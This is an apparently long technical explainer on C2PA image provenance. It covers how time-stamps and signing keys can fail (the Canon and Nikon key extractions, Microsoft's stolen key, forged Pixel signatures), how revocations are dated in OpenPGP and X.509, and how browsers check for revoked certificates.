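A time-stamp over a signature dates the picture only if the signature depends on the picture. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) demonstrates a case where it doesn't. Buchanan photographed a lottery ticket on 28 August 2026, signed the file, and got a genuine time-stamp from a TSA. After that day's EuroMillions draw, Buchanan edited the winning numbers into the picture. The record still validated, with a time-stamp from hours before the draw.

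The trick exploited excluded byte ranges, the parts of a file that the signing software leaves out of the hash. The software lists these ranges in a signed statement, and Buchanan's list covered the whole file. The hash therefore covered no data and still matched after the edit, even though the time-stamping authority had worked correctly.

An outsider can't do this to the agency's picture, because changing the list would break the agency's signature. The attack needs a dishonest signer. If Buchanan's earlier work is right, that requirement is easy to meet, because people could get Google's Pixel camera app to sign claims of their choosing.

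Validators should have rejected this file under version 2.3 of the specification, although Buchanan blames the specification itself. The excluded range that holds the provenance record may contain only the record and padding, and a validator must reject the file if it finds anything else there. Buchanan's single range held the record and the entire photograph. None of the verification tools Buchanan could find flagged the file, so they apparently weren't enforcing the rule.

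Enforcing it wouldn't solve the whole problem, because C2PA also lets signers exclude other parts of a file, such as metadata, and a validator only has to issue an informational notice when they do. This is partly for privacy, so that somebody can remove a location without invalidating the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes location data. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of its photographs, and a validator called Proofmode Verify displayed the false location. This attack does work for outsiders, because the camera had already excluded those bytes from the signature.

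Buchanan's first idea was to remove exclusions from the standard, but some file formats need them. A PNG image, for example, contains checksums that change when software inserts the record. Rejecting files that exclude everything would be easy, but editing even a small excluded part might change how a picture looks. Buchanan therefore recommends that C2PA list exactly which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and require validators to enforce the list. Golaszewski and colleagues would protect the entire file and use additional signatures to allow later removals. Buchanan's proposal looks easier to add to existing products, but it would protect the location only if C2PA left metadata off the list.

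### Renewing time-stamps in an archive

Even a genuine time-stamp becomes weaker evidence as it ages, because somebody may eventually find a way to forge the TSA's signatures or build two files with the same hash. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that this matters more for time-stamps than for some other uses of cryptography. Bank transfers remain valid if somebody later breaks the method that authenticated them, but breaking a hash function casts doubt on every earlier time-stamp that used it.

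The remedy is to stamp the old evidence again while it is still sound. Suppose an archive holds the agency's picture, and the TSA that stamped it in 2025 has a certificate valid until 2035:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | The first TSA stamps the agency's signature. |
| 2034 | The archive has a second TSA stamp the picture, its record and the first time-stamp together, using stronger algorithms. |
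| 2040 | Somebody finds a way to forge the first TSA's signatures. |
| 2046 | A researcher checks the picture. |

The researcher starts with the second time-stamp, which is still secure. It shows that the first one existed in 2034, when nobody could forge it, so the date of 10 June 2025 can be trusted. If the archive had waited until 2041, the second time-stamp would have shown only that a time-stamp resembling the first existed in 2041, when anyone with the new method could have made it.

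The archive also has to save whatever the researcher will need to check the first TSA, because by 2046 that TSA's CA may have stopped publishing revocation information. *MoPS* (2017), a design for long-term storage, includes the data needed to verify the TSA's certificate, along with revocation information collected at renewal.

If the hash function behind a time-stamp is weak, the archive has to hash the picture itself again with a stronger function. Stamping the old time-stamp again is not enough, because the old time-stamp contains only the old hash. Anyone who could build another picture with that hash could present it with the renewed time-stamp. Haber and Stornetta originally thought that stamping the old time-stamp again was enough, and Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later.

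Under RFC 4998, the IETF's format for archive evidence, an archive can time-stamp the old time-stamp if the TSA's certificate or signature algorithm is ageing. If the hash function is ageing, the archive also has to hash the archived files again. The European standards body ETSI defines signature formats in levels. A signer or archive can start with a plain signature, then add a time-stamp, then the certificates and revocation data needed to check the signature, and finally archive time-stamps that it can renew repeatedly.

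The validation rules in C2PA version 2.3 have no such step. A validator compares a time-stamp only with the record's claim or signature, and treats the time-stamp's date as the time of signing. A C2PA time-stamp added in 2034 would therefore be useless, because the record would appear to have been signed after the agency's certificate expired in 2026. The archive would have to keep its renewal evidence separately and check it with other software.

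If C2PA withdrew the first TSA's algorithm completely, validators would ignore the 2025 time-stamp and then reject the picture as expired. C2PA could instead move the algorithm to its list of methods that validators accept only on existing content, but validators would then accept backdated time-stamps from anyone who could forge the algorithm's signatures. A sufficiently large quantum computer could make such forgery possible for all seven signature algorithms that version 2.3 permits, because they all use RSA or elliptic curves.

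### Time-stamps made inside a phone

Google's Pixel 10 can time-stamp pictures offline because it has a built-in TSA. Google (2025) describes a clock in a secure part of the processor, isolated from the clock that the user can set. The phone synchronises the secure clock with a trusted source when online, and the clock keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on. The phone can then stamp a picture as soon as the user presses the shutter. C2PA's certificate policy permits both on-device TSAs and those that a CA runs as a service, according to an excerpt discussed by CAWG, a group working on identity statements for provenance records.

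This design prevents the owner from backdating a picture by setting the phone's clock back, and the phone stamps each picture soon after taking it. But the time-stamp is reliable only if the phone received the correct time, the secure clock stays isolated, and nobody extracts the stamping key or misuses it inside the phone. If the phone is restarted without a signal, it presumably has no trusted clock until it reconnects.

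A time-stamp from the phone is also less independent than one from an outside TSA, because the same device signs the picture and certifies the time. Buchanan was "highly sceptical" of the design but had not tested it. Keeping the clock separate from the camera app may still limit the damage if the app is compromised. An attacker who can get the app to sign false claims but can't reach the clock can pass off a synthetic image as a photograph taken today, but not as one taken last year.

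An attacker who controlled the secure clock or the stamping key could choose any date within the validity period of the phone's TSA certificate. Under version 2.3, validators would not have to check whether a CA had revoked that certificate. That exemption is easier to justify for a few professionally run services than for every Pixel 10.

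## The ways a signing key can fail

C2PA bases trust decisions on the identity of the signer associated with a signing key. A trusted time-stamp shows that a signature existed by a certain date, but not that the rightful holder of the key made it. A key can fail in four ways, which need different remedies.

An attacker may copy Fabrikam's secret key and then sign anything without further access to Fabrikam's equipment. An attacker may also take over the server that holds the key and have it sign false material, without copying the key. A CA may issue a certificate in Fabrikam's name to an impostor, who signs with a key that Fabrikam has never had. Or Fabrikam may lose its key, so that nobody can sign with it. The usual term "key compromise" covers both copying the key and misusing it through the server, because in either case an outsider can obtain signatures from the key.

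| Failure | Who can detect it | How soon | Does a new key cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied key | The holder, if it can compare signatures in circulation with its own records; otherwise whoever exposes a forgery | Often late, possibly never | Only for new content, and only if validators stop accepting the old key |
| Misused device or service | Its maker or operator, or whoever exposes a forgery | When somebody finds the flaw or a fake | No, unless the maker repairs the device first |
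| Certificate issued to the wrong party | The CA, or the company named in the certificate | When one of them sees the certificate or a file signed with it | No; the CA has to revoke the false certificate |
| Lost key | The holder | At the next attempt to sign | Yes |

### Copied keys in Canon and Nikon cameras

Canon and Nikon sold cameras that authenticated their pictures long before C2PA existed. The Associated Press used Canon's system, and both companies promoted their systems for use in evidence. In November 2010 the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced in *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* that it had extracted keys from Canon cameras and signed altered pictures with them. One of the fakes showed an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the moon, and Canon's verification kit accepted it as an original.

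ElcomSoft's analyst explained the weakness in a conference talk, Sklyarov (2011), in *Forging Canon Original Decision Data*. Canon didn't use a key pair. Its cameras computed an HMAC, a number derived from a secret key and some data together, which a checker can verify only by using the same secret key. In the version on the EOS 20D, 5D and 30D, the camera hashed four regions of the file, r₀ to r₃, and computed:

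code = HMAC(K, [H(r₀), H(r₁), H(r₂), H(r₃)])

K = 224 secret bits, the same in every camera of that model, followed by a 32-bit identifier for the individual camera

The camera also wrote the identifier into each picture's metadata, where anyone could read it. Someone who extracted the 224 bits from one EOS 30D could therefore forge pictures from any other EOS 30D without handling it.

Canon changed the design with the EOS 40D in 2007 and gave each camera its own secret value. Extracting one value should then have compromised only one camera, but Sklyarov found that it was enough to forge pictures from any camera with the new design. The verification software apparently didn't check whether the secret value matched the camera identifier.

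Nikon's design was better in one respect, because its verification software needed only the public key, which is no use to a forger. *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011) reports that the cameras hashed the image and the metadata separately and signed both hashes with a 1024-bit RSA key. But the secret key was in the camera, and ElcomSoft extracted it. Katalov, the company's chief executive, listed nine affected models and wrote that the extraction invalidated the signatures from all of Nikon's current cameras, which implies that they shared a key. Imaging Resource's *Exploit found in Nikon Image Authentication, claims ElcomSoft* (2011) noted that the site had not independently verified ElcomSoft's claim, but ElcomSoft published forged pictures that anyone with Nikon's software could test.

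Sklyarov said Canon could do "nothing" for existing models. Katalov thought Nikon could in principle recover by redesigning how its cameras stored the key, generating a new one, admitting the problem publicly and updating the verification software to reject the old key. Even this would have helped only with future pictures. Suppose an insurer had an archive of signed photographs from a Nikon D200. The software could not reject forgeries signed with the old key without also rejecting the insurer's pictures. Neither system, as ElcomSoft described it, included a time-stamp from an outside service that could have separated old pictures from later fakes.

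A time-stamp would have helped only if somebody knew when the key was first stolen, and nobody did. Canon had announced the EOS 20D in August 2004, six years before ElcomSoft reported the flaw. Katalov asked how anyone could know that others hadn't been forging pictures for years. Canon couldn't have found out from its own records, because people can forge pictures with a copied key, and check them, without contacting the manufacturer.

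The manufacturers' responses gave owners little to act on. ElcomSoft reported the Canon flaw in September 2010. Computerworld wrote that a senior technical manager had eventually acknowledged receipt, but Sklyarov's slides from the following spring recorded no response. Nikon replied with a standard message advising ElcomSoft to contact its dealer.

Both systems depended on hiding a secret from the person holding the camera. Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) made this point and added that if one owner extracts the secret, "all cameras fall". Giving each camera its own key prevents one extraction from compromising every camera if the validator ties each key to its camera, which Canon's later version failed to do.

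### The key that Microsoft forgot to retire

A copied key is easier to detect when its owner receives the forged signatures. In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations. The key signed login tokens, which mail servers use to identify logged-in users, so the group could make its own tokens. The main public account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

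Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021, but its systems still accepted it two years later. Microsoft replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys. Unlike the end date in a certificate, the planned retirement date did not make servers reject the key. A separate flaw let this consumer-account key open business and government mailboxes as well.

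The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It saw unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023, about a month after the intrusion began, and an alert its staff had written picked up more the next day. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails in that time. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, according to the Board's timeline, although the Board also dates Microsoft's discovery of the key's role to 26 June.

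Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key and had confirmed none by the time the Board reported. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file saved when a computer fails. It later admitted it had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft suspects the theft is linked to the group's intrusion into its corporate network between April and August 2021, but has no specific evidence of this. If the group stole the key then, retiring it on schedule in March 2021 would have made it useless.

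Invalidating the key appears to have cut off the group's access, since Microsoft saw it turn almost immediately to phishing. But Microsoft controlled the servers that checked the tokens, and a user whose token stops working can log in again. A photo agency can't ask everyone who holds one of its pictures to fetch a new signature, and forged pictures may never pass through its systems. The agency could log every signature it makes so that an investigator could recognise an unlisted one as a forgery, but someone would first have to suspect a picture and ask.

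### A secure chip that signs forgeries

Current phones make signing keys much harder to copy. Google's Pixel phones keep their C2PA signing keys in a security chip, Titan M2, which signs without releasing the key. Writing for Google, Lynch and Hanna (2025) say in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that evaluators have certified the chip as strongly resistant to key extraction. Such a chip would probably have stopped ElcomSoft from extracting the Canon and Nikon keys.

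However, a forger doesn't need to extract the key, as *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 25 August 2026) demonstrated. Anyone with full control of the phone's operating system can impersonate the camera app and have the chip sign a file of their choice. The chip protects the key but can't check whether the data came from the image sensor. Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's camera app, and a video that received YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice.

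Buchanan first took control of the phone through a cheap attack on its hardware, and updates mostly can't fix that kind of weakness. By August, publicly available software could take control of fully updated Pixel phones. Google can patch software flaws, but Buchanan argues that governments and forensics companies keep private stocks of unpatched ones, and forged photographs from such organisations could do serious harm.

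Buchanan reports testing the software method on the Pixel 8a and 9a, whereas Google's announcement concerned the newer Pixel 10. However, contestants at the Pwn2Own hacking competition earned $560,000 for other exploits against the Pixel 10, according to *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026). Prizes of that size suggest that such exploits are still hard to find, but a forger needs only one that gives enough control.

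Google's visible response was narrow. Buchanan reported the weaknesses at least 90 days before publishing them. On the day of publication, YouTube's notice disappeared from the demonstration video. Buchanan assumed that Google had removed it by hand and linked to another video. Three days later, Buchanan signed the lottery-ticket picture, and Verify still accepted that file on 2 October. Buchanan's October post mentions neither a fix nor any revoked certificates. Verify's acceptance of the file doesn't prove that Google revoked nothing, because Golaszewski and colleagues found that conforming validators accept records signed with certificates already known to be compromised.

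Meanwhile, Google began showing these records to more people. A week after Buchanan's first post, Sood (2026) reported in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the Android messaging app could now show how supported media were made. Sood warned that the feature doesn't show whether something is real or fake.

Replacing the key would not stop an attacker who still controls the phone, because the attacker could use the new key too. Google gives every Pixel picture its own key and certificate so that observers cannot link a person's pictures. If Google revoked the certificate behind one fake, the phone could still request a new certificate. The same privacy design may prevent Google from identifying the other fakes made on that phone.

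A flaw in the product itself can allow a signing key to be misused without an attack on the operating system. In 2025 a flaw in Nikon's Z6III let people get the camera to sign images it had not captured. An AI service could make the same kind of error by signing uploaded files as its own output. The maker has to fix such a flaw before issuing new keys, or the new signatures will be no more trustworthy than the old ones.

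### Impostors and lost keys

When a CA issues a certificate to someone impersonating Fabrikam, Fabrikam's own systems may show nothing unusual, because nobody has attacked them. Replacing Fabrikam's key would create work for the company without stopping the impostor. Somebody has to notice the false certificate, and the CA then has to revoke it. Old content is easier to deal with than after a key theft, because Fabrikam made none of the signatures under the false certificate, and verifiers can reject them all without rejecting anything genuine. After a theft, the forged signatures look the same as Fabrikam's own.

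The risk of a certificate going to an impostor depends on how carefully certificate authorities (CAs) check applicants. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*, through the end of 2025 a developer could buy a certificate from any CA and ask to have it added to the interim trust list. Since the start of 2026, conforming products have faced stricter rules, and their CAs must follow C2PA's certificate policy. Careful CAs can still make mistakes, and CAs for websites have issued certificates to impostors despite similar duties.

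Buchanan's demonstration was also close to this kind of failure. Google's certificate correctly named its camera app, but the CA had relied on evidence that the phone was in a trustworthy state when it wasn't.

Loss is the mildest of the four failures, since the old pictures still validate and Fabrikam can carry on with a new key and certificate. But Fabrikam may not know whether the key is only lost. If an employee leaves a laptop containing the key on a train, Fabrikam can't tell whether anyone has copied it and would be wise to revoke the certificate. Backups reduce the risk of loss, but each one is another copy that someone could steal. A chip that never releases its keys protects them from being copied, but they are lost if the chip breaks. This hardly matters for a Pixel phone, which uses each key only once, but it could interrupt the work of an organisation that depends on a single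 long-lived key.

### What hardware, attestation and assurance levels prevent

A secure chip protects a signing key from being copied, but it does little to prevent misuse of the key, as Buchanan showed, and nothing to stop a CA from certifying an impostor's key. Remote attestation is meant to cover part of this gap. The device sends a signed report on its own state, which the recipient uses to decide whether to trust the device. An older C2PA document describes such a report as a signature over an application's data together with statements about the platform's security.

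Google's CA requires this evidence before it certifies a key. Lynch and Hanna list what the CA can verify:

- the request comes from a genuine physical device;
- the device started an approved version of Android;
- its software received security patches recently enough;
- the request comes from a registered app;
- the security chip created the key.

These checks stop someone from obtaining a certificate for a simulated phone, an unregistered app or a key kept in an ordinary file. They also detect when an owner has openly unlocked a phone to install modified system software. They don't reliably detect an attacker who takes over the approved software after the phone has started, because the facts in the report remain true. The CA can require recent patches, which excludes phones with flaws that Google has already fixed, but not phones with unfixed or hardware flaws. Eleven months before Buchanan's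 post, Lynch and Hanna acknowledged that the security of any claim depends on the app and operating system being uncompromised and having current patches.

C2PA assigns products one of two assurance levels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines the level as the degree of confidence that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. Applicants describe how they generate and store keys and how they prevent abuse. Level 2 requires stricter controls than Level 1, backed by hardware, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate authority (CA) SSL.com. The CA may record a lower level in a particular device's certificate than the highest one the product qualifies for.

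An assurance level sets requirements that make a signing key harder to copy or misuse, and it lets validators distinguish between products, but it doesn't block an attack. Buchanan chose Google's camera app because it has Level 2, the highest available. A validator that gave more weight to Level 2 certificates would presumably have given more weight to his fake.

A level's value depends on who tests the product. Golaszewski and colleagues found that version 0.1 of the conformance programme certified products without technical review or defined requirements. C2PA now has written security requirements, which answers part of that criticism, but applicants still submit diagrams and documentation as evidence, and a design that looks sound in documents may still fail under attack. Canon's system was also formally certified. IPA, the Japanese agency responsible for the scheme, lists the EOS-1D Mark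 III and its verification kit, and sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* dates the certification to August 2007 at EAL2, the second-lowest of seven levels. Sklyarov didn't report extracting a key from that model, but the forgery method for Canon's later version of the system worked for any camera that used that version.

Another approach is to sign earlier, before an app or the operating system can substitute a different picture. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs pixel data at the sensor and then develops the picture on Apple's servers, under Apple's signature. This should make Buchanan's kind of forgery harder, because controlling the camera app would no longer be enough. Developers objected that someone could still photograph a screen.

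## Which signatures a revocation should cancel

Hardware can't rule out key theft or misuse, so a CA sometimes has to revoke a signing certificate and decide how far back the revocation should apply. Suppose a thief copied the photo agency's key on 1 May 2025. The agency discovered the theft on 1 July, and its CA revoked the certificate on 5 July. The agency signed genuine pictures on 10 April and 10 June, and the thief signed a forgery on 10 June. Trusted time-stamps establish all three signing dates.

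A revocation is prospective if it cancels only signatures made from then on, and retroactive if it also cancels earlier ones. The result for each picture depends on when the revocation takes effect:

| Revocation takes effect | Genuine picture, 10 April | Genuine picture, 10 June | Forgery, 10 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 5 July | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| From 1 May | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
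| For every signature ever made | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

A prospective revocation makes the thief's new signatures fail verification but leaves the existing forgery valid. Dating the revocation to the theft invalidates the forgery and the agency's own June picture. Cancelling every signature also invalidates the agency's April picture, which the thief couldn't have signed.

No other date gives a better result. If a revocation takes effect at time r, the validator accepts a signature stamped at time s only if s < r. The two June pictures have the same s, so they pass or fail together. More precise time-stamps wouldn't solve this, because if the thief signed at nine in the morning and the agency at noon, any r that cancels the forgery also cancels the agency's picture.

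A revocation date can separate genuine signatures from forged ones only if the holder stopped signing before the thief started, and a holder who doesn't know about the theft has no reason to stop. If the agency signed 200 pictures a day until it discovered the theft, dating the revocation to 1 May would cancel the signatures on about 12,000 genuine pictures. The CA could keep the signatures from May valid by choosing 10 June, the date of the first known forgery. But the thief may have signed and time-stamped other forgeries in May and be waiting to release them.

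### What a time-stamp can save

If a key's revocation is dated 1 May, a picture signed with it in April stays valid only if an outside service time-stamped the signature. Someone who has stolen the key can put any date on a forgery, so the only safe course is to reject pictures signed with that key that have no such time-stamp.

The thief couldn't produce signatures before 1 May, and so can't get an April time-stamp for a forged one. If the time-stamping authority is honest and stamped the signature itself, a time-stamp dated 10 April shows that somebody signed the picture while only the agency had the key.

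That argument depends on knowing when the theft happened, and victims often don't, as in the Canon and Microsoft cases. If the agency had to guess and chose 1 June, any forgeries the thief had time-stamped in May would remain valid. If it chose 1 April, it would lose the 10 April picture unnecessarily.

A cautious agency would backdate the revocation to the last day it could show the key was safe. That might be the day its CA issued the certificate, in which case every signature made under the certificate would fail, even those with a time-stamp.

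### Retired keys and stolen keys in OpenPGP

In OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting and signing email and files, how a revocation affects old signatures depends on why the holder revoked the key. *OpenPGP* (Wouters, 2024), the current version of the standard (RFC 9580), lists reason codes that a holder can include in a revocation. Old signatures remain valid if the holder only retired or replaced the key, but if the key was compromised, "all signatures created by that key are suspect".

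Developers call these soft and hard revocations. *OpenPGP Certificate Grammar* (Gallagher and Gillmor, 2026), a draft update to the standard, allows software to accept a signature dated before a soft revocation. After a hard revocation, software must reject all the key's signatures, whatever their dates, as if the holder had revoked the key in the "infinite past". Only the codes for replacement and retirement are soft, so a revocation with the code for no stated reason is hard.

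If the agency used OpenPGP, it would therefore have to cancel the signatures on all three pictures. It could mention 1 May in the free-text explanation alongside the reason code, but the standard has no code that tells software to accept signatures from before a theft. This has some justification, because the signer normally sets the date in an OpenPGP signature, and a thief could backdate it. Gallagher and Gillmor themselves warn that someone who takes over a shared role, such as chairperson, could date a signature to their predecessor's term.

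Backdating also weakens soft revocation. Suppose the agency retires a key in 2025 and a thief finds a copy on an old disk in 2027. The thief can date a forgery to 2024, and software that follows the draft will accept it. The agency can then issue a hard revocation, but this works only if people who hold its old files check for one. Gallagher and Gillmor write that the only reason to keep checking a key after a soft revocation is that the revocation might be upgraded to a hard one.

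Treating an unstated reason as hard can harm people who lose their keys. Nobody can sign a revocation with a key they no longer have, so OpenPGP programs can prepare one in advance. Sequoia PGP does this when it creates the key, and gives the reason as unspecified because nobody can know it yet. If a fire later destroys the key and its owner publishes the prepared revocation, all the owner's old signatures become invalid, just as they would after a theft, even though nobody else ever had the key.

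Preparing a soft revocation instead wouldn't be enough, because it would bear the date it was made and would cancel everything signed after that date. The owner would have to make a new one regularly, perhaps after each signature. Gallagher and Gillmor raise this idea but leave it as an open question.

### Reason codes and invalidity dates in X.509

X.509, the certificate format that C2PA uses, can record the date of a theft. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for these certificates (RFC 5280), defines two dates for an entry in a revocation list. The revocation date is the day the CA processed the revocation, which was 5 July in the agency's case. The optional invalidity date is the day the key is known or suspected to have been compromised, so the CA could enter 1 May. A validator that used the invalidity date would accept the April picture and reject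 both June ones, while one that used only the revocation date would accept the forgery.

Cooper strongly encourages CAs to publish invalidity dates when they have them, but CAs don't have to, and software may ignore the dates. The standard's basic checking procedure determines whether a certificate is valid now. Support for checking validity on a past date is optional.

The standard has ten reason codes, including ones for a compromised key, a replaced certificate, a change in the holder's affiliation and the end of the holder's operations. Unlike OpenPGP's, they aren't divided into hard and soft. One code removes an entry from a revocation list, and the other nine mean that software should consider the certificate revoked. One of the nine is a temporary hold, which the CA can lift. The agency's CA could have used it on 1 July, while the agency was still finding out what had happened. OpenPGP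 has no equivalent, because its revocations are permanent.

The choice of date matters even more when someone steals a CA's key, because revoking the CA's certificate invalidates every certificate below it. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (Chuat, Abdou and colleagues, 2019) describes PKISN, a proposed system for websites that is meant to limit this damage. A public log time-stamps every certificate, so a CA's certificate can be revoked from a chosen moment without invalidating those the CA issued earlier. Genuine certificates issued after that moment would still fail, but website owners, unlike photographers, could replace them.

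### How CAs date revocations for signed software

Signed programs are the closest precedent for signed pictures, because people keep using them long after the certificates have expired. If a Windows program has a trusted time-stamp, its signature remains valid after the certificate expires unless the CA revokes the certificate. The same rule applies to malware, whose makers have used stolen or fraudulently obtained certificates in attacks such as Stuxnet, Flame and Duqu.

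In *The Broken Shield* (2018), Kim, Kwon and colleagues studied how well revocation worked against signed malware. They collected 145,582 code-signing certificates from about 965,000 signed files and used them to identify 215 revocation lists used only for code signing.

The lists don't show when a CA published a revocation. In code signing, the revocation date in an entry is the date from which signatures are no longer valid. CAs often backdate it, although under Cooper's standard it should be the day the CA processed the revocation. Kim and colleagues therefore downloaded the lists every day from 16 April to 10 September 2017 and recorded when each new entry appeared. They found 2,617 newly revoked certificates.

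They then searched for malware signed under those certificates, using data from the security company Symantec and from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus programs. They found signed samples for 254 of the certificates. For each one, they measured the time from the first detection of malware signed under it to the day its revocation appeared on a list. The median was 38 days, but the mean was 171.4 because some revocations took far longer, up to 1,553 days.

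Industry rules at the time gave CAs seven days to revoke after someone reported a problem, unless the certificate's owner had a good reason for delay. A longer gap doesn't prove that a CA broke these rules, because the antivirus companies may not have told it what they found.

In the agency's case, this delay is the four days between 1 and 5 July. It excludes the two months in which the theft went unnoticed, and Kim and colleagues couldn't measure that kind of delay. They also left out certificates that no CA had revoked by the end of the study. Both omissions make the results look better than reality. An earlier study by some of the same researchers included never-revoked certificates and estimated that 80% of compromised certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after they first signed malware.

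A CA also can't revoke a certificate for malware that nobody has found. To estimate how much was missing, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one source knows of n₁ certificates that have signed malware, another knows of n₂, and p certificates appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / p

If Symantec knew of 100 certificates and VirusTotal of 80, with 20 in common, VirusTotal would have found a fifth of Symantec's certificates. Its 80 would then probably be about a fifth of all the certificates, which gives a total of about 400. With the real data, the estimate ranged from 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates, on average 2.74 times as many as the two sources had found between them. The method assumes the sources are independent, but security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Kim and colleagues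 therefore treat it as a minimum.

### Badly chosen dates

Of the 145,582 certificates, CAs had revoked 5,410. The effective dates they chose fell into three groups:

| Revocation takes effect | Certificates | Time-stamped programs it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the issue date | 929 | All |
| After the issue date, up to expiry | 4,349 | Those signed from that date on |
| After expiry | 132 | None |

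Kim and colleagues call a revocation hard if it reaches back to the certificate's issue date and soft if it takes effect later. In OpenPGP, the same terms describe the reason for the revocation. By Kim and colleagues' definition, 83% of the revocations were soft. A soft revocation keeps genuine older programs working, which matters if a thief stole the certificate from a real software company.

If a CA issued the certificate to a malware author, there are probably no genuine programs to protect, and the CA should cancel every signature made with it. Such certificates seem to be common. Kim and colleagues cite research in which about 60% of compromised certificates had signed malware within a month of being issued, which suggests that criminals had acquired many of them for that purpose. Underground markets sold ordinary code-signing certificates for $350 to $1,000. The figures in the table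 cover revocations for any reason, including harmless ones, so they don't show how many of the soft revocations should have been hard.

The 132 revocations dated after expiry are harder to defend because they cancelled no valid signatures. Validators already reject programs stamped after the certificate expired.

 

Kim and colleagues also looked for revocations that took effect too late to cancel known malware. They had signing dates for programs signed under 1,022 revoked certificates, of which 891 had soft revocations. For 45 of the 891, the CA set the revocation to take effect after the earliest malware signature, which left the signatures on 250 malicious programs valid. These dates were between one and 1,019 days too late. The paper's opening summary gives higher totals of 62 certificates and 402 programs.

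Kim and colleagues describe these as errors, but some of the CAs may not have seen the earliest malware when they chose a date. The agency's CA would face the same risk if it dated the revocation to the first known forgery, because an earlier one could turn up later.

### Keeping revocations available

Website CAs can safely drop revocations of expired certificates, but if a code-signing CA does this, signatures on time-stamped malware can become valid again. Kim and colleagues saw 278 certificates appear on revocation lists and then disappear. One CA explained that its system had been deleting entries after the certificates expired, and fixed the fault. Windows could often still get the correct revocation status by querying the CA through OCSP, but 4,878 certificates in the collection relied solely on lists that had lost entries.

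Thirteen revocation lists were never reachable during the study. The web domain for one was up for sale because the reseller that had issued the certificates had closed that part of its business. If Windows couldn't find out whether a program's certificate had been revoked, it usually ran the program without a warning. Signed pictures would need revocation records that last for decades.

### Recording what the holder signed

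Kim and colleagues propose a public log in which CAs record the code-signing certificates they issue and software publishers record a hash of every program they sign for release. If a publisher found an entry it hadn't made, it would know that somebody else was using its key. The date of the entry would help the CA decide how far back to revoke.

A thief would have no reason to add forgeries to the log unless validators rejected anything missing from it. Under that rule, the agency could go through the entries for 10 June and identify its own picture, which it couldn't do with a revocation date. An ordinary X.509 revocation list couldn't be used to tell validators which picture is genuine, because its entries identify certificates rather than individual signatures.

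## How web browsers check for revoked certificates

A revocation has no effect until it reaches the software that checks signatures. Browser makers have worked on this problem much longer than C2PA has and on a larger scale, with about 900 million valid website certificates in late 2024. They have tried published lists, online queries, answers supplied by the website, and compact sets of revocation data that the browser downloads in advance.

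### Lists, queries and stapled answers

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). Each certificate contains the address of its CA's list. The browser downloads the list, checks the CA's signature and looks for the certificate's serial number. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) gives the example of a list with 1,562 entries from Let's Encrypt, the largest CA for websites. Let's Encrypt issued the list on 22 April 2026 and promised the next one by 1 May, so a browser that kept a copy could miss a new revocation for up to nine days.

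Revocation lists can be large. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) collected 2,800 of them. Half were under 900 bytes, but these short lists covered few certificates. A browser had to download 51 KB to check the median certificate, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB. CAs can split their lists, as DigiCert planned to do from 15 September 2026, but each part could still reach about 9.5 MB, which is too much to download while somebody waits for a page.

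With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends the CA a certificate's serial number and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The exchange usually takes less than 1 KB, but it delays the page. Adam Langley, of Google's Chrome security team, put the median delay at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). The query also tells the CA which website the person at a given internet address is visiting, and anyone on the network path can read it too, because browsers usually send it unencrypted. The answer may also be out of date, because CAs can prepare answers in advance. One in APNIC's article was valid for seven days.

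Stapling avoids most of these problems. The website requests its certificate's status from the CA every few days and sends the signed answer to each visitor along with the certificate. The browser makes no extra connection, and the CA learns nothing about the visitors. However, a stapled answer is typically valid for four days, according to Chuat and colleagues, so a thief who saved one just before the revocation could use it for that long.

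A thief can also leave the answer out, and most browsers would then connect anyway. To prevent this, a CA can put a "must-staple" marker in a certificate, which tells browsers to reject the certificate if no answer comes with it. APNIC asks why a server would send visitors proof that its own certificate had been revoked. An honest server wouldn't, but the method is aimed at a thief's server, which can't get a new "good" answer after the revocation and needs one only if the certificate has the marker.

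### Why a failed check lets the attacker through

If a browser requests a certificate's revocation status and gets no reply, it can refuse the connection (hard failure) or accept the certificate anyway (soft failure). Most browsers adopted soft failure.

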